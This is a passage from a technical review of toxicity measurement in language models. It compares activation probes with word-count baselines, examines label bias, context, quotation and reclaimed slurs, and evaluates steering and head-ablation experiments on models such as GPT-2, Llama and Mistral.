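The usual lexical baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which record how often each word occurs in a text and give less weight to words found in most texts. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained such a classifier on ToxicChat, a collection of messages from chatbot users. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.98 for a probe of Qwen 2.5 7B. They also transferred the probe to Qwen 2.5 3B, where its AUROC was 0.95, and to Mistral 7B, where it was 0.93, without using labels for either model.

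Word counts come fairly close to a probe on ordinary test data. But the probe, in its own model, puts only 2.4% of pairs of toxic and harmless texts in the wrong order, compared with 9.7% for the word-count baseline.

Lee and Kondor then made the words less useful for predicting toxicity. In one test, they removed every message containing any of the 50 most predictive words. In another, they chose toxic and harmless messages with similar vocabulary. The table compares their results with those of Tsatsos, whose baseline used short character sequences because these did better than whole words.

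| Property | Test texts | Text-only baseline (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | all ToxicChat messages | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Toxicity | messages without the 50 words | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | messages with similar vocabulary | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Harmful requests | XSTest | 0.73 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Harmful requests | OR-Bench | 0.64 | 0.67 to 0.84 |

The toxicity rows use the probe transferred to Qwen 2.5 3B. Its gain over the baseline is largest when the 50 words are missing, but this test favours the probe. Lee and Kondor chose the words that helped the baseline most, so they removed the toxic messages that the baseline detected most easily. They also removed harmless messages with alarming words, which are likely false positives for a probe. That may be why the probe's AUROC rose slightly. The test with similar vocabulary is fairer. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.10 in that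 test, so the probe evidently relies on words to some extent, but it still did much better than the baseline.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes on deliberately misleading wording. The probes predict whether a request requires an AI system to look something up, process information, or change something in the outside world. One deceptive query mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the system must check live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

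On ordinary queries, probes of four models got all three labels right 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for the text-only baselines. On deceptive queries, the probes got all three right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 39% for the best baseline. Probes can therefore detect more than surface wording, although misleading words still lowered their accuracy by over 30 percentage points. The same may not hold for toxicity, because it is a different property and because language models wrote and screened the deceptive queries.

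For some other properties, probes do only slightly better than methods based on word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC of probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even fine-tuning a whole network may add little. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish text that scored 0.911, averaged over categories, compared with 0.868 for word and character counts.

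*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a single number:

gain = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the strongest baseline

One baseline is to always guess the more common label. A weak baseline exaggerates the probe's gain, so a toxicity study should also try a baseline that uses character sequences, which can catch misspelled swearwords. Baselines should get all the labels the probe had. Lee and Kondor's baseline scored 0.90 with about 5,000 labels but 0.84 with 500.

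A probe may use more than the words in a text even when its gain over the baseline is near zero, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. A third classifier that receives both scores can test for this. If it does clearly better on new texts than the baseline alone, the activations add information that the baseline lacks.

### How biased labels enter a probe

A probe can pick up bias from the choice of training comments even when every label is correct. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues described this problem in a toxicity classifier they trained on Wikipedia comments. Words such as "gay" were much more common in the toxic comments than in the others, so the classifier treated the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

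An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an identity term occurs in 3% of toxic comments and 0.3% of harmless ones. Its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by 10. If 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in Jigsaw's data, the odds for a comment that contains the term and no other evidence are:

(0.096 / 0.904) × 10 = 1.06

This corresponds to a probability of 51%, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag a neutral sentence for mentioning the group. Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless texts that contained the terms. A term that is equally common in both classes doesn't change the odds.

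The residual stream contains information about which words are in the text, so a probe can also learn to associate the names of groups with toxicity. In Cho and colleagues' study, the tokens closest to the identity-attack probe included "gays" and "Jews". This association may come entirely from the probe's training data, so the list doesn't show that the model itself links these groups with toxicity. Researchers can check by retraining the probe on data in which each group appears equally often in toxic and non-toxic comments. If harmless sentences about a group still score higher than similar sentences about other people, the model's own representations are a more likely cause.

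An overall AUROC can hide false positives caused by a group's name, because few comments mention any one group. A more sensitive test compares only harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. If the resulting AUROC is much lower than the overall figure, the probe is scoring the group's name as abuse.

Raters can also introduce bias through their labels. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Raters were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

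More comments labelled by the same raters won't correct this bias, and a test on held-out labels won't reveal it. Suppose raters wrongly mark 200 of 1,000 harmless comments in a dialect as toxic. A probe that reproduces all the raters' labels has perfect accuracy on those labels but a false positive rate of 20% for the dialect. To expose the error, researchers need to collect new labels from people who know the dialect, then compare false positive rates between dialects at the same threshold. The models themselves also warrant caution, because *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open collections of training text.

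Newer systems still flag groups at different rates. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mention transgender people and 22% of those that mention cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 30% and 19%. These rates apply only to sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in content, for example if web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic. The C4 word list also flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, 77% against 49%, while the Hatebase list flagged them slightly less often.

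Biased labels can also make an experiment seem to confirm a mistaken finding. Suppose a researcher ranks neurons by how well they separate toxic from harmless comments, and one of the top neurons responds to the names of minority groups. Weakening that neuron may make the model write less about these groups. An external scorer with the same bias will then give the output lower toxicity scores, even if the model is as insulting as before. The researcher can check for this by replacing the names of groups with "people" in the output from before and after the change, then scoring both again. If most of the improvement disappears, it came from the model naming the groups less often.

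## Effects of context

Context affects toxicity measurements in two ways. It can change whether a text is toxic, because a word that insults someone in one sentence may be harmless in another. It can also change what a part of the model does, because a neuron that promotes swearwords may be active on one prompt and inactive on another.

### One insult in five sentences

This table shows five uses of the same masked insult. The last two columns are predictions based on how the measures work, not experimental results. Counterspeech means a reply that objects to abuse.

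| Use | Example | Toxic? | Listed words in the text | Expected probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You're a b\*tch." | yes | 1 | high |
| Quoted | "The report says he called her a b\*tch." | no | 1 | fairly high |
| Negated | "You're not a b\*tch." | usually not | 1 | high |
| Counterspeech | "Calling her a b\*tch is wrong." | no | 1 | fairly high |
| Reclaimed | "Happy birthday, b\*tch, love you!" | not between friends | 1 | high |

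A word list gives all five sentences a count of 1 because it only detects whether the word is present. Counting the toxic words that a neuron's value vector promotes doesn't distinguish the sentences either, since the value vector is the same for all of them. A count based on activations would vary, but it would depend on the likely next word rather than on whether the sentence is toxic.

The probe score depends on how much the model has combined the insult with the words around it. In Jigsaw's data, most comments with this word are probably toxic, while "not" and "report" occur in all kinds of comments. A probe that relies mainly on individual words would give the insult a large positive weight and "not" almost none, so all five scores would be high. If the model represents "not a b\*tch" differently from "a b\*tch", a probe could learn to use the difference if it had enough training examples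 of this kind.

Word order strictly limits how context can affect a probe's score at a token, because the token's activations depend only on the text so far. The activations at the insult can contain information about the condemnation in "It's wrong to call her a b\*tch", but not in "Calling her a b\*tch is wrong", where the condemnation comes later. Comparing the probe's scores at the insult in the two sentences would show whether the score reflects the condemnation.

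### How often context changes human labels

Jigsaw's raters judged each comment without seeing the conversation around it. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters. They gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two separate groups of crowd-workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people from each group rated each comment.

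The two groups labelled 13 comments (5.2%) differently. Nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. One of the four asked whether an emblem meant "Flaming gays", which looked hostile without the previous comment, about a flame on a gay pride emblem.

The figure of 5.2% understates the effect on toxic comments, because most comments were harmless in both conditions. The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic and the group with context labelled 16, but they agreed on only seven. Of the 20 comments that at least one group called toxic, 13 changed label. Some would have changed anyway, since two groups of three raters disagree about borderline comments even when they see the same text. A third group, also without context, would have shown how many labels change for this reason.

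Pavlopoulos and his co-authors then collected ratings for 20,000 more comments, half of them with context. Raters called 1.5% of the comments with context toxic and 0.6% of those without it, so context seems to reveal toxicity more often than it removes it.

Giving classifiers the previous comment brought no clear benefit. AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.819 for Perspective and from 0.781 to 0.817 for a classifier trained on Civil Comments, but neither gain was statistically significant. Classifiers designed to use context showed no consistent improvement. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that too few comments depend on context for a classifier to learn from them. The experiment could also easily have missed a gain of 0.03, because only about 30 of the roughly 2,000 comments in each test set were toxic, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of about 0.05.

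If researchers build a probe by running a model on a whole conversation but use Jigsaw's labels, the activations contain information that the raters never had. The probe may then give a better answer than the label and still count as wrong.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as in a quotation. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether automatic systems make this distinction. They paired hateful statements with experts' rebuttals. The results below are for detecting hate speech.

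| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

HateBERT flagged 24% of the counterspeech replies but only 22% of the hateful statements, so it was no better than chance on these pairs. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged counterspeech, but it missed most of the hateful statements. Judging by the percentages, there were about 90 texts of each type, so differences of a few points mean little. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, it misclassified 20% of the counterspeech as use.

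Many of these pairs share a claim instead of a slur. For example, one reply repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy while explaining where the stereotype came from. A list of toxic words would match nothing in either text, so it would miss the hateful statement but correctly leave the counterspeech unflagged.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, generated 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur. One reports that someone called a woman [slur], and the other says that calling a woman [slur] is wrong. Yadav and Bhardwaj label the first misogynistic, although it could also be a neutral report. A rule that flags every sentence with a slur is therefore right on exactly half of these sentences.

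Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which a classifier gets both sentences right. The slur rule scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%. The best of five simple text classifiers got 93% of sentences and about four in five pairs right. It accepted all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 insults. When the training and test data also included misogyny without slurs and harmless remarks about women, a similar classifier wrongly flagged 32% of the condemnations and missed 25% of the insults.

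These classifiers received only the text, and they succeeded largely by learning words such as *galat* ("wrong"). A toxicity probe could pass the same test in the same way, so tests that use matched pairs still need a lexical baseline.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that targets them, using it as a sign of pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in 59% of them.

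Agreement between the systems and the community was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts and was lowest for the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones, so it seems to have responded to the slur alone. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, which may partly explain its failure on social media posts.

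Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a moderation system can't know from the post. Probes have the same limit because activations can't contain facts about the author that are absent from the text. A researcher could add a line about the author before the post and see whether the probe score changes.

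Chance and Chang also changed the written policy of another system, ShieldGemma, by adding a sentence that allows reclaimed language. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the average gap between the groups grew a little, though Chance and Chang describe the change as a uniform shift that didn't improve ShieldGemma's ability to tell the two apart.

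A probe trained on raters' labels can reproduce their mistakes here, as it does with dialect. Retraining the probe on labels from the community would show whether its errors come from the labels or from the model.

### When a "toxic" neuron is inactive

A neuron promotes its words more strongly when its activation is higher. Suppose a swearword's score is 2 points higher than a neutral word's. An activation of 3 multiplies the odds of the swearword against the neutral word by exp(6), or about 400, while an activation of 0.05 multiplies them by only exp(0.1), or about 1.1. A word count based on weights is the same in both cases.

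Lee, Yang, Li and their colleagues measured the activations of toxic neurons on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. Their averages don't show how active these neurons are on ordinary writing, or on quoted and reclaimed insults. Recording activations on many sentences of each type would show this. A neuron that is as active after a quoted insult as after a direct one probably responds to the word, while one that is active only after direct insults responds to something closer to hostility.

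### What DART's two sets of prompts can show

DART, the word count for attention heads, compares each head's output on toxic and non-toxic comments. A head with a high count on both sets promotes listed words whatever the prompt. If the count is higher on toxic prompts, the head's output depends on the prompt, but that doesn't by itself make the head a special source of toxicity. Insults are more likely to follow a hostile comment, so any component that helps predict the next word will tend to promote more of them. The trained lenses that Pettyjohn and colleagues used can make this problem worse, because they may decode a sign of hostility as a list of insults.

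One correction is to compare each head with the average head on the same prompts. The counts in this table are invented.

| Head | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Increase | Increase beyond the average head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average head | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head A | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Head A promotes more listed words than the average head on both sets, but toxic prompts raise its count no more than usual. Only head B responds unusually strongly to toxic prompts. However, it might be copying words from the prompt, since toxic prompts often already contain an insult. Replacing the insult with an unusual harmless word, such as "walrus", would test this. If head B then promotes "walrus", it copies words of any kind.

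### Short insults in long texts

How much averaging dilutes a short insult depends on the length of the text and on how much the token scores vary. Suppose *k* tokens of an insult each have a probe score of *s*, while the other tokens have an average score of *b* and a standard deviation of σ. In a text of T tokens, the insult raises the average score by k(s − b)/T. If the token scores are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about σ/√T. The size of the signal, in standard deviations, is therefore:

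k(s − b) / (σ√T)

For a three-token insult with s = 8, b = −1 and σ = 2, this gives:

| Tokens in the text | Average score without the insult | Average score with it | Difference in standard deviations | Expected highest token score without the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 1.70 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.73 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −0.97 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

Lowering the threshold for longer texts can't solve the problem, because at 1,000 tokens the insult changes the average score by less than the average normally varies. Using the highest token score instead gives the text with the insult a score of about 8 at every length, but the highest score in harmless texts rises with length. A threshold of 5 would flag about 1% of harmless texts with 10 tokens and 74% of those with 1,000.

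Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks worked poorly on long prompts when trained on short ones. One of their solutions takes a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, a run that contains the whole three-token insult averages 1.7, however long the text is, and a single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum.

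"Maximum pooling" can also mean taking the highest value in each dimension before applying the probe, which can combine values from different tokens. For example, if two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe direction is (1, −1), they score 3 and −3, so the highest score is 3. Taking the maximum in each dimension first gives (3, 3), which scores 0.

Comparisons of pooling methods on other tasks have no consistent winner:

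- For detecting false answers, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that taking the maximum in each dimension did worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings. When a small network transformed each token's activations first, it did better in all twelve.
- For sentences on environmental, social and governance topics, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for the environmental task and maximum pooling best for the other two.
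- For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the last token better than maximum pooling in all three models they tested. They had fitted their probe directions to last-token activations, which favours that method.

Context is another reason to be careful with the maximum, because later text can't lower it once an insult has produced a high score. Ending the sentence with "is wrong" therefore has no effect. An average can fall as the text continues, though slowly. The last token's activations can reflect both the insult and the condemnation, if the model has carried that information forward. The last token is therefore more promising for quotations and counterspeech, while the maximum is better suited to finding one slur in a long post.

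### How far the influence of words persists

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested researchers' common assumption that early layers represent words and later layers represent meaning. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to judge whether texts have similar meanings, using sets of three sentences: an original *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *x* that shares many words with the original but means something else. A toxicity version might use "You're not an idiot" as *a*, "You're perfectly bright" as *p* and "You're an idiot" as *x*.

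A layer succeeds on a set if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

dist(a, p) < min[dist(a, x), dist(p, x)]

Shared words misled the models at every depth, though less often in later layers. Instruction-tuned models did better than pre-trained ones only from about the middle of the network onwards. The two models trained on similarity of meaning were almost perfect on factual statements in which the distractor had a different name. They often failed, however, on descriptions in which only a property, such as a colour, or a relation between objects had changed. A toxicity probe needs to detect similarly small changes, such as who is insulting whom.

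The change from words to meaning was also uneven. Rizwan and his co-authors trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. The probes' accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then recovered somewhat before declining near the output. Layers about 40% to 60% of the way through the network also did poorly on many tests of meaning, and errors from shared words were especially common there. Failing to recover individual swearwords from a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the layer represents meaning instead.

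Averaged activations generally did better than the last token in these tests, most clearly on the factual statements. Atil and colleagues found the opposite for toxicity probes. The results are compatible, because the distance between two vectors depends on all their dimensions, while a trained probe can ignore those that mostly reflect wording. A toxicity probe may therefore not make the errors that Rizwan and colleagues found, but those errors are a good reason to test a probe at several layers with sentences that share words but differ in meaning.

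### Separating words from meaning

A test of both influences needs four kinds of sentence. The numbers in this example are invented probe scores.

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed word | "You're an idiot." (5) | "Nobody should call you an idiot." (4) |
| No listed word | "You have the brains of a doorknob." (1) | "You have the keys to the front door." (0) |

Comparing sentences within a row keeps the listed word fixed and varies the meaning. Comparing the two toxic sentences keeps the hostile meaning roughly fixed and varies the words. The average effects are:

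effect of the word = [(5 + 4) − (1 + 0)] / 2 = 4

effect of the meaning = [(5 + 1) − (4 + 0)] / 2 = 1

This probe responds four times as strongly to the word as to the meaning. A real test needs many sentences of each kind, and people should rate them all, since the researcher's own view of what is toxic may not be typical.

Earlier work on probes for malicious requests suggests why both comparisons are necessary. When Wang and colleagues kept the phrasing of the requests but made the content harmless, their probes raised many false alarms. The probes also recognised only between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in two collections they hadn't been trained on.

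The test sentences must not contain accidental clues. Yadav and Bhardwaj found a dataset in which placeholders for masked words appeared only in misogynistic comments, so a rule that checked for a placeholder was right every time. Researchers should mask words in print but give the model the original text. All sentences built from one template should also go in either the training data or the test data, not both. In the same dataset, simple classifiers had an F1 score of almost 1.00 with random splits and between 0.66 and 0.93 with separate templates. Some toxic sentences should contain words of condemnation, as in "It's wrong that an idiot like you can vote." Otherwise a probe can pass by treating "wrong" as a sign of harmless text.

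Different patterns of scores would support different conclusions:

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| Only the word matters | The probe detects vocabulary, and a word list would serve as well. |
| Only the meaning matters | The activations contain information about hostility beyond the listed words. |
| Both matter | The probe will agree with a word list on most comments but less often on quotations and veiled insults. |
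| Meaning matters only when the word is present | The probe can tell use from mention but misses insults without listed words. |
| Neither matters | The probe relies on something else in its training data, such as topic or length. |

Researchers can use the same sentences to test a neuron or an attention head by replacing the probe score with its activation or the number of toxic words it promotes. To count promoted words, they should cut off each sentence where the next word could be an insult. If a head's count rises only when the prompt contains an insult, the head may be copying that insult, but copying can't explain a rise after hostile text without any listed words.

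## Checking a measurement by changing the model

If a component or direction carries toxicity, changing it should affect the toxicity of the output more than a random change of the same size does, without ruining the text.

The edited model must still produce readable text, because gibberish contains few insults. In an extreme case from *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (May 2026), a strong edit to ten MLP layers of Llama 3.2 reduced the share of output that a safety classifier labeled unsafe from 39.8% to 0%. But perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297, so the model had stopped producing language. An equally strong edit to Gemma 2 also made the text unreadable, but the unsafe share rose by 21 percentage points. A rise or fall in the score therefore means little when the text is broken.

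### Controls

A convincing experiment includes several comparisons:

- Subtract random directions of the same length. In GPT-2 medium, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with a swearword's unembedding row, so it barely changes that word's logit. A toxicity direction that can't beat this control has failed an easy test.
- Match the damage as well as the length. If the toxicity direction raises perplexity by 8%, strengthen the random change until it does the same, then compare toxicity.
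- Test several strengths. One setting can't show whether toxicity falls steadily or only when the text breaks down.
- Subtract a meaningful direction for something else, such as informality. If this reduces toxicity as much, the original direction may not be specific to toxicity.

Researchers compute perplexity either on fixed human-written text or on the model's own output. Fixed text is the safer choice, because a model that repeats one phrase endlessly can have a low perplexity on its own output.

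### Steering GPT-2 medium

Lee and colleagues subtracted three kinds of vector from the last layer's residual stream in GPT-2 medium. They chose the strength of each so that perplexity on Wikipedia text was close to that of their DPO model. F1 measures word overlap with the original Wikipedia continuations.

| Change | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
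| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Subtract the leading SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

All three vectors cut toxicity substantially with a modest rise in perplexity. The probe cut toxicity most, but it also raised perplexity most. If toxicity fell in proportion to the rise in perplexity, the value vector would reach a toxicity of about 0.28 at the probe's perplexity, so the difference in perplexity explains only part of the gap between the two.

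The results don't include a random direction for comparison. A random direction would probably have done much worse, because it has little effect on any particular word, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The experiment is also a limited test of whether the model uses the direction to represent hostility, because so little happens after the last layer. Ignoring normalisation, subtracting α**w** from the residual stream there lowers the logit of token *t* by α **u**_t · **w** on every prompt. Steering at this point therefore applies a fixed penalty to each token, and the penalty is largest for the words closest to the probe, which are swearwords. Lee and colleagues' examples are consistent with such a penalty. When they subtracted the value vector, the model continued "Holy" with "Cow" instead of "sh\*t", and "You are such a piece of" with "work". Subtracting a direction from an earlier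 layer would be a better test, since later layers could then respond to the change.

Yang and colleagues repeated the last-layer experiment in four models and scored the output with Detoxify. They report the logarithm of perplexity, which is converted here to ordinary perplexity.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: probe subtracted | Toxicity: DPO | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: probe subtracted | Perplexity: DPO |
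|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 100 | 250 | 172 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The probe direction reduced toxicity in every model, but perplexity rose by 12% in GPT-2 and by 60% to 150% in the others. When perplexity rises that much, it is important to compare the result with a random direction matched for perplexity, because a large change in a random direction might also have reduced toxicity noticeably.

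### Choosing attention heads by necessity and sufficiency

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, did include a random control. They steer selected attention heads, and their main question is how to select them. The usual method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each head's output and picks the heads whose probes are most accurate. Wang and colleagues instead rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):

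PNS = P(toxic if the feature is present, and not toxic if it is absent)

Suppose that out of 100 texts, 30 would be toxic only with the feature, 10 would be toxic either way and 60 would never be toxic. The PNS is then 0.30. The 10 texts don't add to it because the feature isn't necessary for their toxicity, and the 60 don't because the feature isn't sufficient to make them toxic.

Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so the team estimates a lower bound from recorded activations. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from one head's output and from a 32-number summary of what all the heads share, such as topic and style. Let bᵢ be the head's contribution to the prediction for text *i* and gᵢ the contribution of the shared summary, both measured from their averages. The head's score is then proportional to:

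Σᵢ (bᵢ² + 2bᵢgᵢ) = Σᵢ [(bᵢ + gᵢ)² − gᵢ²]

The right-hand side is how much the head increases the spread of the predictions. The score is thus a refined kind of probing, computed without changing the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't fully identify causes, and they rely on experiments for support.

In the experiment with random heads, they steered 36 heads of Llama 3 8B on prompts based on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech. They pushed each head's output from toxic towards non-toxic, using the average difference between paired sentences similar to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 to 2.

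| Heads steered | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 13.0 | 1.50 |
| 36 random heads | 0.245 | 14.9 | 1.36 |
| 36 heads with the most accurate probes | 0.204 | 14.2 | 1.67 |
| 36 heads with the highest PNS scores | 0.173 | 14.8 | 1.69 |

Steering random heads raised perplexity about as much as steering the PNS heads, but it reduced toxicity by only 2%, compared with 31% for the PNS heads. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. The pushes may have differed in length, since a head whose output hardly differs between toxic and non-toxic sentences gets a smaller push at the same strength setting, but the similar perplexity makes this less of a concern.

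Another control is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic sentences among the retrieved pairs before averaging the differences, and toxicity returned almost to its original level (0.248). But shuffling can't change an unweighted average of differences. If the non-toxic values are 1 and 3 and the toxic ones 4 and 8, the differences add up to −8 however they are paired. The formula they give for the control would therefore produce the ordinary difference of means. That should still have worked as a steering direction, so their code may have shuffled something else.

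They also removed heads without any steering. Removing the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores lowered toxicity by 16% and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Removing the 36 with the most accurate probes lowered toxicity by only 4% and raised perplexity to 30.5. So a head that predicts toxicity well can be a poor target, as the work on separate recognition and production circuits would suggest.

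Toxicity was 1 to 5 percentage points lower with the PNS heads than with the probe-selected heads in all twelve comparisons, which covered four models and three datasets. On the larger Vicuna 13B, however, steering lowered toxicity only from 0.213 to 0.204 at the best of four settings.

The results at different strengths show why testing one setting isn't enough. On prompts from ParaDetox, steering 18 heads of Mistral 7B at strength 2 reduced toxicity from 0.310 to 0.289. At strength 5, toxicity fell to 0.046, but perplexity rose from 9 to 72 and fluency dropped to 0.30. In Qwen 7B, doubling the strength on 72 heads made the output slightly more toxic. Steering can also harm abilities that perplexity doesn't measure well. Steering 36 heads of Llama at strength 5 lowered its accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

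Two of the researchers also rated output from 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced it. They judged 24% of the original model's text toxic and 18% of the steered model's, a difference of three or four outputs. The published averages aren't possible if both people gave every output a yes-or-no rating, so some ratings may be missing. The result is consistent with steering reducing toxicity, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

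### Directions built from words

Researchers can build a toxicity direction from the unembedding rows or embeddings of toxic words instead of from labelled comments. Two studies that did so seem to disagree about whether this works.

Pettyjohn and colleagues took the listed words that DART found in the most toxic head of GPT-2 Small and combined them into a single vector through the unembedding matrix. They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and subtracted the result from that head's output. Toxicity fell by about 29% and perplexity rose by 5%. Larger strengths reduced toxicity further but did more damage. When they built the vector from the word list itself, the model collapsed.

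Yang and colleagues computed a direction from just ten words by averaging the embeddings of five swearwords and subtracting the average of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They used this direction in place of a probe to edit activations. The table shows toxicity when they edited 60% of the neurons.

| Model | Original | DPO | Edit guided by the probe | Edit guided by ten words |
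|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.159 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.258 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.098 | 0.162 |

The ten words did nearly as well as the probe but trailed it in every model at all three settings tested. They also caused one apparent breakdown, when editing 80% of the neurons raised Llama's perplexity from 7 to about 340, compared with 9 for the probe. F1 was no worse than with the probe, so it is unclear how bad the text was.

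Pettyjohn and colleagues put the vector itself into the model. Yang and colleagues used theirs only to sort neurons, lowering the activations of neurons whose value vectors point towards the toxic words and raising those of neurons whose value vectors point away. They changed each activation by 1% of its size.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the same way. If 60% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 59,000, each contribute one unit of push away from toxicity, the total is 59,000 units. With random signs, the pushes would typically add up to √59,000, or about 243 units. In unrelated directions, the edits behave more like random pushes and largely cancel. Errors in the word direction also matter less when the direction is used only to sort neurons. If 20% of them are put on the wrong side, the net push is still 60% of the maximum.

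A vector that enters the model directly has no such protection, and its length may explain the collapse. Pettyjohn and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the words' rows or added them. If they added them, a longer list gives a much longer vector. For N rows of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to one another, the sum has a length of:

√[N + 0.3N(N − 1)]

This is 6.1 for 10 words and 274 for 500, so the same strength setting would push the model 45 times as hard with the longer list. The similarity of 0.3 is invented, but any positive value has this effect if the list is long enough.

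Subtracting the neutral words may also help, because unembedding rows can share features unrelated to toxicity, such as being common English words. Subtracting the average of "hello" and "thanks" removes much of what all words share, which a sum of toxic words would keep. The words a head already promotes are a natural choice to subtract from that head, because this mostly cancels its own output. Subtracting a full list adds something new, because the list contains many words the head never promotes.

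A researcher could test which explanation is right by subtracting the ten-word direction from the head in Pettyjohn's study and using the full list to sort the neurons in Yang's, with all vectors scaled to the same length. Neither study compared its toxic words with an equal number of food words, which would test whether the words' toxicity matters.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

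Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, also started from words, but used them to find features in existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a sequence of profane and derogatory terms through each autoencoder and kept the features that activated most strongly or on the most tokens. They then discarded those whose descriptions seemed irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer.

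They tested the features in two ways. In ablation, they set a feature's activation to zero, which removes only what the feature contributes on that text. In steering, they subtracted the feature's decoder direction **d**, the direction it writes, whether or not the feature was active:

x′ = x − s · a_max · **d**

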